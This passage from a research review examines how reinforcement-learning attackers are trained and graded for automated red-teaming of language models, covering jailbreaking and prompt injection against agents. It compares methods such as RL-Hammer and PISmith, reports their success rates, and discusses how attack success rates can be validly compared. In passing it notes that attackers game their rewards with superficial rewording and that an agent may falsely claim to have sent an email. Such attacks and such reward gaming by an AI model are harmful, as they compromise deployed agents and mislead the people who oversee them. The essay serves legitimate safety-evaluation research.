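where R(x; g) is the average score of attack x when the goal is g.

Both the attacker and the grader need to be given the goal. If only the grader had it, the attacker would do best by writing whichever attack satisfied the most goals. With 100 equally common goals that each require a different reply, it could succeed at most 1% of the time. The alternative is to train a separate attacker for each goal, which multiplies the training compute.

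A sceptic could object that being "one function" means little, because any collection of unrelated graders becomes a single function if it has an extra input that selects among them. The practical difference is that a language model can grade a new goal as soon as someone describes it, while a programmatic check needs new code. This difference hardly matters for running the baseline, because the training algorithm needs only a number for each attack. The objection is stronger against averaging success rates across goals than against training on those goals.

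### What the grader has to see

A good answer to the user's request can match the goal by coincidence, so telling the grader the goal is not always enough. One remedy is to give the grader the request as a third input. Another is to choose test cases without this overlap, as He and colleagues do by defining an injected task as one that differs from the user's.

When the target is an agent, a model that acts by calling tools, its final reply is also poor evidence of what it did. The agent may claim to have sent an email when it didn't, or send one without mentioning it. He et al. therefore apply their success test to the whole run, including the tool calls.

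AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark, checks the result of those calls. It simulates email, banking, travel booking and Slack, and pairs ordinary user tasks with injected ones in more than 900 combinations. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) describes AgentDojo's graders as deterministic functions that inspect the environment after the agent has finished, testing, for example, whether an email went out or money moved. Hofer and colleagues chose AgentDojo partly because such checks separate attacks that work from tool calls the agent hallucinated.

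AgentDojo also tests whether the agent can complete each injected task when the user asks for it directly, which gives a rough ceiling on the attack success rate. *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails* (Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) reports a ceiling of 63% for GPT-4o and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The paper's attacker reached 51% and 26%, so some attacks may have failed because the agent couldn't do the task, rather than because it resisted.

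A check on the final state returns only yes or no, so an attacker learns little from failed attempts. Hofer and colleagues dealt with this by using two graders. They adapted TAP, a search method in which a language model repeatedly rewrites an attack, and guided it with a judge that scores each attempt from 1 to 10, giving credit for partial progress. The judge sees the user's task, the attacker's goal, the tool calls that would achieve that goal and the agent's response. AgentDojo's checks then determine which attacks count as successes.

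### Building a classifier for each harm

An older way to deal with a missing grader is to build one. In *Explore, Establish, Exploit*, Casper, Lin and colleagues (2023) objected that most automated red-teaming assumes a ready-made classifier for the failure it seeks. If such a classifier exists, they argued, developers can use it to filter out the bad text and need a red team less. In their procedure, the red team samples widely from the target, has people label the samples, trains a classifier on the labels, and then uses RL to train an attacker against that classifier.

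Casper and colleagues applied this to false statements by GPT-3. Contractors labelled 20,000 of the model's statements as true by common knowledge, false by common knowledge or neither, with two labels for each statement. As a control, the team trained another attacker against classifiers built from an existing dataset of true and false claims. That attacker learned to write toxic nonsense, which the classifiers reliably marked as false. The attacker trained on the new labels instead wrote prompts about US politics that drew responses on topics associated with misinformation. The "neither" label probably helped, because the classifier could apply it to text that makes no claim.

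This route produces one grader per harm because the labels define the harm. Casper and colleagues needed separate sets of classifiers for toxicity and falsehood. Each classifier is still a function R(y) of the response alone, so the method suits harms that are visible in the text but not prompt injection.

Labelling responses separately for each goal would avoid this problem, but it would take a lot of work. At 20,000 statements per goal, the 200 goals that Beutel and colleagues requested in a single prompt would need 4 million labelled statements. A narrow goal would need far fewer labels than falsehood did, but each goal would still need its own set. A language model given a description of the goal can grade responses without these labels.

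### Why HarmBench left RL out

Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, had a grader of this kind for jailbreaking ten months before Beutel and colleagues published. HarmBench is a benchmark of 510 harmful behaviours, 400 of them purely textual. For each behaviour, an attack method writes N attacks, and the success rate is

ASR(g) = (1/N) · Σ c(yᵢ, g)

where yᵢ is the target's response to the i-th attack, g is the behaviour, and the classifier c returns 1 if the response exhibits the behaviour and 0 if not. (The original uses the same letters differently, with y for the behaviour and g for the attack method.) For most behaviours, c is a fine-tuned Llama 2 model. A separate program handles copyrighted text.

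A generic harm score works better for jailbreaking than for prompt injection, but Mazeika and colleagues still required the classifier to take the requested behaviour into account. One of their tests used harmful responses that showed a different behaviour from the one requested. A generic harm grader would count these as successes, while HarmBench counts them as failures. HarmBench's own classifier was right on 93.4% of them, compared with 72.8% for Llama Guard and 35.2% for two metrics from earlier jailbreaking work.

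HarmBench compared 18 attack methods on 33 models and defences. It included two prompting methods from Perez and colleagues, but not the RL method from the same paper. Mazeika and colleagues say they left it out because fine-tuning an attacker for each behaviour would have exceeded their compute budget. The textual behaviours alone would have required 400 training runs for every target. The grader was not an obstacle, and they even supplied a second classifier for attack methods to optimise against.

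Perez and colleagues' attacker has no input for a goal, so it needs a separate training run for each one. Later RL attackers are given the goal in their prompt, so a single training run can cover many goals. According to He and colleagues, this also shares exploration across tasks.

### Plain RL on prompt injection

Wen and colleagues trained an attacker of this kind in 2025. A program parses the target's output and gives the attacker a reward of 1 if the target carried out the intended action with the right parameters, and 0 otherwise. They used InjecAgent, a benchmark in which an agent has one tool for the user's task and another that the attacker wants it to misuse. They first trained the attacker with plain GRPO, the algorithm in Tava's experiments, adding only a KL penalty to this reward. The attacker succeeded about 60% of the time against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has no special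 defence against injection. Against commercial models and models trained to resist injections, its success rate stayed near zero even after long training.

They traced the failure to sparse rewards and developed a new version, RL-Hammer, which drops the KL penalty and trains against an easy and a hard target at once, with partial credit for breaking only one. It reached attack success rates of 98% on GPT-4o and 72% on GPT-5.

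Wen and colleagues then ran the same method on jailbreaking, with HarmBench's classifier as the judge, and succeeded on 99% of goals against GPT-4o and 97% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On InjecAgent, the success rates against those two targets were 98% and 83%. One RL method therefore has results on both tasks that Beutel and colleagues studied, with a different goal-specific grader for each. This is the most direct evidence that the experiment can be run without a generic harm grader.

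*PISmith* makes this comparison against a baseline labelled vanilla. Its three RL attackers started from the same 4-billion-parameter model and used the same training data. The baseline has a binary reward for fulfilling the injected task and a KL penalty, so it closely follows the vanilla objective with R(y; g) in place of R(y). The first row of the table shows average results against Meta-SecAlign-8B, which was fine-tuned to resist injections, on 13 benchmarks of question answering, document retrieval and long texts. GPT-4o-mini judged success on these benchmarks, and the attackers had trained on only 100 examples from one of them. The other rows are for InjecAgent. In each cell, the first figure is the success rate of a single attack and the second is the share of cases in which at least one of ten attacks succeeded.

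| Test and target | Vanilla GRPO | RL-Hammer | *PISmith* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 benchmarks, Meta-SecAlign-8B | 5% / 13% | 48% / 70% | 87% / 100% |
| InjecAgent, Meta-SecAlign-8B | 6% / 11% | 98% / 100% | 99% / 100% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o-mini | 46% / 60% | 94% / 100% | 99% / 100% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4.1-nano | 61% / 75% | 95% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5-nano | 11% / 24% | 86% / 96% | 95% / 100% |

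Vanilla RL is a weak baseline here, but it is still informative because its single-attack success rate on InjecAgent varies by target, from 6% to 61%. On the 13 benchmarks, it did worse than all three search methods, which averaged between 11% and 21% without training an attacker. However, those methods optimise a new attack for each test case, while the RL attackers had to generalise from their training examples.

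*PISmith* attributes the weak result to rare successes. When almost every attack fails, GRPO converges on the few that worked and stops exploring before it finds better ones. *PISmith* therefore rewards randomness in the attacker's word choices when they become too predictable, and does so more strongly when the success rate is low. It also gives rare successes more weight in the updates. Removing the randomness bonus cut the average single-attack success rate from 87% to 9%, and removing the extra weight instead cut it to 57%.

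### When the grader returns only zeros

A goal-specific grader makes training possible in principle, but the attacker also has to succeed occasionally. *Climbing the Hill* (Yin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested RL-Hammer and *PISmith* on AgentDyn, a benchmark of 560 injection cases in realistic agent tasks. The targets were two versions of GPT-5.6, which OpenAI had trained to resist injections. Both methods scored 0% against both versions, even with ten attempts per case.

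The reason is that GRPO only compares attacks within a group, so it learns nothing when all K of them fail or all succeed. If each attack succeeds with probability s, the chance that a group is informative is

1 − (1 − s)ᴷ − sᴷ

With groups of eight and a success rate of 1%, about one group in 13 is informative. At one success in 100,000 attacks, it is one in 12,500. If no attack ever succeeds, the reward is always zero, and the attacker is no better off than it would be without a grader.

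Yin and colleagues solved this by training one attacker against progressively harder targets, first GPT-5-nano, then GPT-5.6-Luna, then GPT-5.6-Terra, without changing the grader. The final attacker succeeded within ten attempts in 93.8% of cases against Luna and 45.0% against Terra. Success depended on the earlier targets. Starting with GPT-4o-mini instead of GPT-5-nano left success against Luna at 1.4%, and skipping Luna left success against Terra at 1.6%.

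Running only the two standard methods on these targets would produce a valid but useless comparison. Both would score zero, which shows that neither could start learning, but not which is better once learning starts. This problem is separate from the one Beutel and colleagues raised, and a better grader would help only if it gave partial credit to failed attacks.

### Programmatic checks as rewards

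Chen, Zhang and Tramèr (2026), in *Learning to Inject*, added exactly this kind of partial credit. Their method, AutoInject, takes its main reward from AgentDojo's checks. The full reward is a weighted sum:

R = α · r_sec + β · r_util + γ · r_pref

Here r_sec records whether the agent carried out the injected task, and r_util whether it also completed the user's. The third term, r_pref, comes from a language model that compares each new attack with the best one so far and estimates the probability that the new one is more likely to succeed. It still varies when both attacks have failed, so the attacker always has something to learn from. (The weight β has nothing to do with the KL penalty's β.)

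AutoInject is not a vanilla baseline because of r_pref, but it shows that RL can use checks on an agent's environment as rewards, even though these checks were designed for evaluation. Chen and colleagues ran separate training for every pair of user task and injected task, which had required too much computation for HarmBench. They reduced the computation by using a 1.5-billion-parameter attacker and limiting it to 260 attempts per pair. On the full benchmark of 949 pairs, AutoInject succeeded on 58% against Gemini 2.5 Flash, 48% against GPT-4.1-nano and 11% against GPT-5-nano. The best hand-written templates reached 24%, 20% and 2% against the same models.

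At OpenAI, Wallace and colleagues used goal-specific rewards on a much larger scale. They trained their attacker, GPT-Red, with roughly as much compute as the RL stage of recent GPT-5 models, and its reward depended on the task. For direct prompt injection, in which a user tries to override the developer's instructions, code checked whether the target broke a rule, such as never revealing a PIN. For indirect injection, the attacker was rewarded for reaching an assigned goal, such as getting the agent to leak simulated private data, while editing only what a real attacker could edit. For jailbreaking, a rubric measured how close the response came to the most harmful possible answer. GPT-Red learned from all of these rewards, so it didn't need a generic grader.

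Wallace and colleagues compared GPT-Red with human red-teamers and a prompted GPT-5.5, but not with the two standard baselines. They also trained attackers against targets that did not learn, a setup closer to vanilla RL. They reported, without giving figures, that these attackers did well mainly against the target they had trained on and were more likely to collapse onto a few strategies.

### Curiosity still has no comparison

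Vanilla RL now has results on prompt injection, but no study appears to have run Hong and colleagues' curiosity-driven objective there, even though R(y; g) could replace R(y) in it just as easily, with the novelty terms unchanged.

The closest experiment is by Wen and colleagues, who added diversity rewards to RL-Hammer. Two of these rewards resemble the novelty terms of the curiosity objective, since one penalises shared word sequences (BLEU) and the other similar embeddings. The table shows how similar the resulting attacks were on three measures, the last of which is GPT-4o-mini's judgement. Lower numbers mean more varied attacks. The first row covers the attacker's goals planted without rewriting.

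| Diversity reward | BLEU | Embedding similarity | Judged similarity | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goals alone, no attacker | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.00 | 31% |
| None | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 100% |
| BLEU | 0.02 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 100% |
| Embedding | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.01 | 99% |
| BLEU and embedding | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.01 | 97% |

Beutel and colleagues' experiment left open whether a goal-specific grader prevents collapse by itself. The first two rows show that it did not in this set-up. The goals varied widely, but an attacker rewarded only for reaching them produced much less varied attacks. Wen and colleagues observe that it often settled on one template that worked for any goal.

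The diversity rewards improved the diversity scores with almost no loss of attack success. But when Wen and colleagues read the attacks, they found that the attacker had made superficial changes to the text and kept the same strategy. The language model judge did not detect this and rated the attacks from the embedding reward as almost entirely dissimilar. The same superficial changes might also satisfy the diversity terms in Hong and colleagues' reward, though their method compares each attack with the whole training history and keeps the KL penalty that RL-Hammer drops.

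*PISmith* also uses a randomness bonus on prompt injection, which is similar to the third curiosity term, the entropy bonus. Researchers have therefore tried something like each part of the curiosity reward on prompt injection, but not all the parts together.

A comparison would be useful because success rates alone can mislead on this task. *AutoPI* (2026) describes RL attackers for prompt injection as rewarded for each successful attempt, and treats the number of distinct techniques that work for an attacker as a separate aim. In an example from He and colleagues, the *PISmith* attacker succeeded 69% of the time in training against a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, and RL-Hammer succeeded 33% of the time. They then trained the model separately to resist each attacker's attacks. Against the strongest of three unfamiliar attacks, the model trained on *PISmith* attacks failed 47.5% of the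 time, and the one trained on RL-Hammer's attacks failed 27.5%.

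## Whether a baseline given goal-specific rewards is still the same method

*PISmith* uses the name "Vanilla GRPO" for an attacker whose reward depends on its current goal. Beutel and colleagues use "vanilla RL" for an attacker trained on a generic harm score. By their definition, vanilla RL for prompt injection cannot exist, even if later papers use similar names for their baselines. The dispute is partly about a name, but it also affects which experiments count as missing from Beutel and colleagues' paper.

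### What has to change

The grader is replaceable in both baselines. Perez and colleagues suggested a Python function as one option, and Hong and colleagues write that their method "can be applied to any other metric" besides toxicity. In Hong and colleagues' full objective, the attacker also reads a prompt z, drawn from a dataset, before it writes an attack. In the text continuation experiments, z was the opening of a film review, but it could be a goal instead. The obstacle is that the reward, R(y), does not depend on z.

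Vanilla RL therefore needs three changes before it can pursue many goals:

- The grader scores each response against its goal, so R(y) becomes R(y; g).
- The attacker's prompt contains the goal.
- The training algorithm compares each attack's reward with the rewards of other attacks on the same goal.

A grader that has been told the goal can still credit responses that don't achieve it. Liu, Kemik and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming*, trained attackers against the safety filters of a financial services application. They gave their judge, the language model Opus 4.8, the goal and its success criterion. They found 274 responses that the judge credited as successes although its explanation pointed to some other kind of bad behaviour, and one of them confirmed by hand that none had achieved the goal. Because they searched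 for such cases, the number is not an estimate of how common the error is. But in each case the attacker got credit for an off-goal success, much as it would from a generic grader.

The third change matters because some goals are harder than others. Liu and colleagues train on

A = (r − μ) / (σ + 0.1)

where r is an attack's reward, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for attacks on the same goal. Suppose attacks on an easy goal average 0.9 and attacks on a hard goal average 0.1. Against the overall mean of 0.5, a weak attack on the easy goal that scores 0.8 looks good, and a promising attack on the hard goal that scores 0.3 looks bad. Against the means for their own goals, the first is 0.1 below and the second 0.2 above.

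Subtracting either mean gives the same expected update, because a baseline that does not depend on the attack cancels out in expectation. Using the goal's own mean mainly reduces noise. Dividing by the standard deviation, σ, changes the objective, though only slightly. With a yes/no reward, σ is 0.3 for a goal that succeeds 10% of the time and 0.5 for one that succeeds half the time, so attacks on the harder goal count about 1.7 times as much. GRPO normalizes rewards this way by default, so anyone who trains with it has already made the third change.

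After all three changes, the attacker still earns a reward only for success. With an RBR as the grader, this is RL with RBRs alone. Beutel and colleagues next multiply the success score by a reward for staying close to the example attack in the prompt, which gives their single-step method. The table shows each method as it would apply to prompt injection, with the two original baselines for comparison.

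| Method | Success score | What the attacker reads | Other terms in the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla RL, original | R(y) | A general prompt | KL penalty |
| Vanilla RL with goals | R(y; g) | The goal | KL penalty |
| Single-step method | R(y; g) | The goal and an example attack | Similarity to the example, length |
| Multi-step method | R(y; g) | The same, plus its earlier attempts | Similarity, length, difference from earlier attempts |
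| Curiosity, original | R(y) | A general prompt | KL penalty, entropy, novelty |
| Curiosity with goals | R(y; g) | The goal | KL penalty, entropy, novelty |

### What the baseline is for

There is a good argument against calling the second row "vanilla". Beutel and colleagues list automatically generating a reward for each goal among their main contributions, so an attacker trained on those rewards already uses part of the new method. Comparing the whole method with that attacker would understate how far it improves on earlier work. But the similarity and diversity rewards are also contributions, and the only way to measure what they add is to train an attacker with the rest of the method.

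These arguments are about different questions. Nobody can test on prompt injection whether the whole system beats earlier ones as published, because the earlier ones need a score that does not exist there. The injection experiment could have tested whether the added rewards help, but it lacks the two arms needed. One is RL with RBRs alone, which only requires setting the similarity reward to a constant. The other is the curiosity objective with the RBR in place of R(y) and the other terms unchanged. Beutel and colleagues could have built both arms, since they had already written the RBRs for this experiment and implemented the novelty terms for jailbreaking. At three training runs per method, the two arms would have added six runs to the nine they did.

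Two red-teaming methods can use the same kind of reward and still differ greatly. The reward that Wallace and colleagues describe for GPT-Red has no novelty term, so on that basis alone it would count as vanilla RL. But GPT-Red can also try out attacks on the target before submitting one, and it trains against many targets at once. In preliminary runs with a single target that learned alongside it, the attacker often collapsed onto a narrow class of attacks. Adding more targets, especially ones robust to different attacks, encouraged it to look for weaknesses specific to each target. A vanilla RL baseline is therefore informative only if it uses the same starting model, prompts, targets and training data as the method under test.

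### The jailbreaking experiment

A generic grader exists for jailbreaking, so Beutel and colleagues could run both baselines with the reward they were designed for. They took requests from a dataset that human red-teamers had written for Anthropic, keeping only conversations with a single user message. A language model turned each request into a goal and a criterion, producing 5,000 training examples and 654 test examples. The target and the attackers' starting model were the same as in the injection experiment.

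Their own methods used the average of two success scores:

R_success = 0.5 · R(y; g) + 0.5 · R(y)

R(y; g) is the RBR for the goal, and R(y) is the highest score that OpenAI's Moderation API gives the response in any category of unsafe content. The vanilla baseline used R(y) alone. The curiosity baseline added Hong and colleagues' novelty and entropy terms with the weights they recommended, but compared each attack only with the last ten batches rather than the whole training history. Both baselines also had the length penalty.

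As with prompt injection, the table gives averages over ten attempts per goal, with error ranges across three training runs. Success here means a moderation score above 0.5.

| Method | Diversity | Style diversity | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot prompting, no RL | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.01 |
| Vanilla RL | 0.02 ± 0.02 | 0.05 ± 0.07 | 0.96 ± 0.05 |
| Curiosity | 0.08 ± 0.02 | 0.21 ± 0.09 | 0.69 ± 0.42 |
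| RL with RBR and similarity reward | 0.11 ± 0.01 | 0.31 ± 0.04 | 0.89 ± 0.05 |
| Multi-step RL | 0.15 ± 0.03 | 0.38 ± 0.14 | 0.86 ± 0.09 |
| Multi-step RL with style diversity | 0.14 ± 0.02 | 0.48 ± 0.04 | 0.79 ± 0.13 |

All three new methods produce more varied attacks than either baseline, but their success rates are 7 to 17 percentage points lower than vanilla RL's. The multi-step reward also has a clearer effect here than it had on prompt injection, since the full method's style diversity exceeds the single-step method's by far more than the error ranges. The curiosity result is hard to interpret because its success rate varied so much between runs. The rate was high on the first attempt at each goal and then dropped. If only the best of the ten attempts counts, vanilla RL and multi-step RL both succeed on every goal.

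To separate the effects of the RBR and the similarity reward, Beutel and colleagues trained more attackers with only one of the two, running each configuration once. The similarity reward alone raised diversity considerably. The RBR alone did not, and that attacker performed much like vanilla RL.

This is the only test Beutel and colleagues report of an attacker with RBRs and no similarity reward, and its collapse gives little indication of how RL with RBRs alone would have done in the missing prompt injection arm. The moderation score still made up half of this attacker's success reward. Suppose an attacker that ignores its goals scores 0.9 on moderation and 0 on the RBR, for an average of 0.45, while one that pursues them scores 0.4 on both, for an average of 0.40. The attacker then does better by ignoring its goals. Multiplying the two scores would reverse the order, with 0 for ignoring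 the goals and 0.16 for pursuing them. Beutel and colleagues mention multiplication as an alternative but used the average. They observe that their attackers mostly optimised the moderation score, and they point out that this problem does not arise on prompt injection, where the RBR is the only success score.

### The same attacks, rescored by goal

Beutel and colleagues also graded the jailbreaking attacks by whether each response met the criterion for its own goal. Vanilla RL's score fell from 0.96 to 0, and the curiosity baseline's fell from 0.69 to 0.01. Their single-step method's score fell from 0.89 to 0.15, and the multi-step methods' scores fell from 0.86 and 0.79 to 0.03.

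The baselines had learned to produce unsafe responses regardless of the goal, which is unsurprising because nothing in their reward depended on it. They probably had the goals in their prompts, since Beutel and colleagues describe the baselines as differing in their rewards and ran every method on each test goal. If so, the goal had almost no effect without a matching reward.

The rescoring can't show how either baseline would do with a reward for reaching its goals. The result is also awkward for the new methods, whose reward did include the goals. The multi-step attackers met the criterion at a rate of 0.03, or about 20 times in each round of 654 attacks, compared with about 7 for curiosity and 98 for the single-step method. Beutel and colleagues call these values relatively low and attribute them to the difficulty of satisfying both scores at once. A goal-specific reward is evidently not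 enough when the attacker also receives a generic reward that is easier to earn.

*Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* gives some idea of what plain RL can do when the goal-specific score is the only measure of success. It trained Qwen3-8B as the attacker, using GRPO with a small KL penalty and putting the goal in the attacker's prompt. A larger model wrote a grading rubric for each goal, and a judge applied it. The best attacker received a reward of 1 for a success, 0 for a failure and −0.2 for output in the wrong format. It succeeded 85% of the time on the training goals when tested with new prompts, compared with 34% for the untrained model. On goals outside the training set, which separate detection programs graded, the success rate rose from 21% to 29%, and an attacker trained against a different target reached 38%.

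These are single runs on other models and other goals, so they can't be compared with Beutel and colleagues' figures. The results are also partly due to the prompts, each of which contained a specific example of the goal and a suggested way to disguise the request. Still, the zero in the rescoring seems to come from the reward that Beutel and colleagues gave their vanilla baseline rather than from a limit of plain RL.

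### Curiosity with another reward

The same substitution should work for curiosity-driven red-teaming, and some evidence suggests that it does. In *CALM*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2 to attack four models of up to 8 billion parameters, using a success reward, a novelty bonus and a KL penalty. In one task, a programmatic check gave a success reward of 1 if the response contained any name from a list that included US senators. In the other, the attacker had to use a non-toxic prompt to elicit a toxic response about a public figure, with toxicity defined by a list of offensive words.

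Their novelty bonus works on tokens, the word fragments that a language model writes one at a time. Two small networks learn to predict the outputs of fixed random networks from each token's embedding. The learning networks predict badly for tokens they have rarely seen, so the product of their errors measures novelty. One keeps learning throughout training, while the other restarts after every batch.

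On the name task, Zheng and colleagues found that vanilla RL and CALM both improved steadily, and that CALM's runs varied less. On toxic completion, CALM beat both vanilla RL and Hong and colleagues' method by more than 35% against GPT-2 and more than 50% against Llama-3-8B. Using Hong and colleagues' novelty terms, which compare whole attacks, worked worse on that task than using no novelty terms. Curiosity can evidently work with a programmatic check, but how well it works depends on the form of the bonus.

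*CALM* does not settle the case of many goals, however, because its name check accepts any name on the list, whichever senators the attacker's prompt was about. In one printed example, the prompt concerned the senators for Florida and the target named senators for Arizona and South Carolina. Beutel and colleagues' rescoring exposed the same failure to account for the goal. The reward in *CALM* is programmatic but still generic, so its novelty bonus was never tested under a change of goal.

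### Novelty across many goals

Hong and colleagues' attacker chose what to attack as well as how, so a new topic was a real discovery. When each attack is assigned a goal, a new topic may only mean that the goal has changed. In *CoFiBreak*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how goal and strategy affect the similarity between attacks, using 50 harmful goals. With one embedding model, two attacks that shared both goal and strategy had an average cosine similarity of 0.72. Changing the strategy lowered it to 0.65, while changing the goal lowered it to 0.35. Across two embedding models and two lists of strategies, changing the goal lowered similarity 2.3 to 5.4 times as much as changing the strategy.

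A small example shows how this affects a novelty bonus. Suppose sharing a goal adds 0.8 to the similarity of two attacks, sharing a tactic adds 0.2, and novelty is 1 minus similarity. The attacker has written one attack so far, using tactic 1 on goal A. The table gives the novelty of its next attack under three designs: a shared memory of all past attacks, a separate memory for each goal, and a shared memory with Beutel and colleagues' style projection, which removes the goal's part of the embedding before comparing attacks.

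| Next attack | Shared memory | Separate memory per goal | Shared memory, style only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal A, tactic 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Goal A, tactic 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Goal B, tactic 1 | 0.8 | 1 (no history) | 0 |
| Goal B, tactic 2 | 1 | 1 (no history) | 1 |

With a shared memory, an old tactic on a new goal gets four times the bonus of a new tactic on the old goal. A separate memory for each goal does not compare attacks across goals, so it does not reward the change of goal itself. But each new goal starts with an empty history, so the attacker can reuse one template on each and still get the bonus. Only the style projection gives the same bonus for a new tactic on either goal and none for reusing the old one.

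Comparing rewards within each goal, the third change to vanilla RL, partly fixes the problem with the shared memory. Every attack on goal B receives the same 0.8 for its subject, and subtracting the group's mean cancels it. But attackers still have an incentive to stray from their assigned goal. An attacker assigned goal A can earn 0.8 by writing about something else in its usual style. A new tactic on goal A earns only 0.2 plus its chance of success, so if novelty and success are weighted equally, straying brings a higher expected reward whenever that chance is below 60%. Beutel and colleagues' injection attackers began with a success rate of about 2%. A separate memory for each goal does not help, because an off-topic attack still looks just as novel compared with past attacks on goal A. The projection does help, because it removes the reward for changing the subject.

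Other designs, like Beutel and colleagues' multiplied reward, tie the reward for novelty to success or to the goal. In the warm-up stage of *Jailbreak-R1* (2025), the attacker receives a reward of 1 if a classifier labels its attack consistent with the goal, alongside a reward for diversity. Song and colleagues give diversity rewards only to attacks that pass an effectiveness threshold. When they lowered the threshold to zero, diversity rose from 0.26 to 0.32, but the success rate of single attacks fell from 67% to 41%.

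The goal affects measured diversity enough to mislead anyone comparing finished attackers. Song and colleagues measured the diversity of several attackers' output on the AdvBench benchmark before and after removing the information that identified the goal from the embeddings. ADV-LLM's score fell from 0.305 to 0.004, so nearly all of its apparent diversity had come from the benchmark's list of goals. The score for Song and colleagues' own attacker fell only from 0.372 to 0.363.

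Reinforcement learning researchers had earlier faced the choice between lifelong and episodic memory in games where the map changes from one episode to the next. *A Study of Global and Episodic Bonuses for Exploration in Contextual MDPs* (Henaff, Jiang and Raileanu, 2023) compares a lifelong bonus, based on all past experience, with an episodic bonus, based only on the current episode. In the main test, an agent had to cross a series of rooms, and both bonuses counted the positions it had visited. With a single map, the agent earned an average reward of 0.99 with the lifelong bonus and 0.83 with the episodic bonus. With ten maps, it earned 0.02 with the lifelong bonus and 0.78 with the episodic bonus. A position that is familiar on one map may be unexplored on another, and wording already used often for one goal may likewise be new for another.

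Two of their other results complicate the choice. When the bonus counted the game's messages instead of positions, an agent with lifelong memory earned 0.99 even though no map repeated. The messages meant the same thing on every map, which is the property the style projection is meant to give tactics. On a single map with many dead ends, an agent with episode memory earned only 0.10, compared with 0.96 for one with lifelong memory. An agent that forgets everything between episodes can explore the same dead end each time and collect the same bonus.

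Beutel and colleagues' multi-step reward has the second weakness in principle, since an attacker could run through the same five tactics on every goal without losing any diversity reward. Henaff and colleagues got more robust results by multiplying the two bonuses. Song and colleagues also combine two comparisons, one with other current attacks on the same goal and one with a store of earlier attacks on all goals. They first erase the goal from each embedding. In a test on 30 goals, the combination gave a diversity of 0.26, versus 0.22 for the same-goal comparison alone and 0.21 for the store alone. Without the erasure, diversity fell to 0.22, but the success rate of single attacks rose from 67% to 71%.

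Adapting curiosity-driven red-teaming to many goals therefore changes the method more than adapting vanilla RL does. Vanilla RL only rewards success, so a new grader leaves its objective unchanged. Curiosity's distinctive part is its memory, which using separate memories or a style projection would change. The fairest baseline for prompt injection would keep Hong and colleagues' shared memory and change only the grader, the prompt and the normalisation, with any redesigned memory tested as a further arm. Beutel and colleagues were less strict on jailbreaking, where they cut the memory to ten batches and still called the result the curiosity baseline.

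## Whether success rates from goal-specific graders can be compared at all

Running the two missing arms would add two success rates to the prompt injection table, but those rates may not be enough to rank the methods. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that red-teaming research often makes such rankings without good grounds, because a higher success rate may not show that an attack is stronger or a target less safe.

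### Two conditions for a comparison

Chouldechova and colleagues use an example from medicine in which 65% of patients survive on a new treatment and 40% survive on the standard one. We can't conclude that the new treatment is better if the 65% is survival after two years and the 40% is survival after three. Adding more patients would not fix the comparison, because the two figures estimate different things.

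An attack success rate is also an estimate. It stands for the probability that a method would succeed on a goal drawn from some larger population, and the useful comparison is between those probabilities. Two conditions together make it sound:

- Conceptual coherence: it must make sense to compare the two probabilities. Researchers can check this by writing down what counts as success, which population the goals come from, and what the attacker knows and may do.
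- Measurement validity: the success rates must measure those probabilities accurately. The grader has to agree with the definition of success, and the test goals have to represent the population.

A definition of misbehaviour has to be relevant to safety as well as precise. If someone defined misbehaviour as any response containing the word "hibiscus", a program could grade every response correctly without measuring safety.

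These conditions do not rule out goal-specific graders. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that using the same procedure twice is neither necessary nor sufficient for a valid comparison. A test for toxic speech in Canada needs different procedures for English and French, but the results are comparable if both procedures use the same definition of toxicity. Two versions of a system can get incomparable scores on the same benchmark if the developers trained the newer version on the benchmark's contents. RBRs resemble the Canadian case because they use a different question for each goal but one definition of success. The lack of a single grader is therefore not in itself a reason against averaging success rates over many goals.

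An attacker's average success rate depends on the mix of goals. If it succeeds 80% of the time on easy goals and 10% on hard ones, it scores 45% on an even mix and 73% when nine goals in ten are easy. Rates can therefore be compared between attackers that face the same goals, but not across papers that use different ones. Beutel and colleagues deliberately chose irrelevant goals, so their injection rates can rank attackers on such goals but do not estimate the danger from real attackers, who presumably pursue goals they care about.

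### A jailbreak rate beside an injection rate

The single-step attacker succeeded 89% of the time on jailbreaking and 32% on prompt injection. Beutel and colleagues say that injection "appears to be relatively hard", since no method reached 50%. The two rates meet neither condition for comparison, so they don't show that GPT-4 Turbo resisted injections better than jailbreaks.

Comparisons of success rates between the two tasks are not coherent, because the tasks define success differently, draw their goals from different sources, and deliver the attack to the target by different routes. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a milder version of this problem in studies that compare jailbreak rates across categories of harm. These studies don't match the difficulty of the prompts, so one category's prompts may be much harder than another's. Chouldechova and colleagues would accept the comparison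 if each set of prompts reflected what people ask a deployed system, because the rates would then measure how often each failure happens in use. Beutel and colleagues did not draw either of their goal sets that way.

The choice of grader also decides which task looks harder. The table sets the injection results beside both scores for the jailbreaking attacks.

| Attacker | Jailbreaking, moderation score | Jailbreaking, RBR | Injection, RBR |
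|---|---|---|---|
| Single-step | 0.89 | 0.15 | 0.32 |
| Multi-step | 0.86 | 0.03 | 0.42 |
| Multi-step with style diversity | 0.79 | 0.03 | 0.35 |

Jailbreaking looks much easier than injection when measured with the moderation score, but much harder when both tasks are graded with RBRs. The second comparison is no better than the first, because the jailbreaking attackers had mostly optimized for the moderation score and would probably have met more criteria if trained on the RBRs alone.

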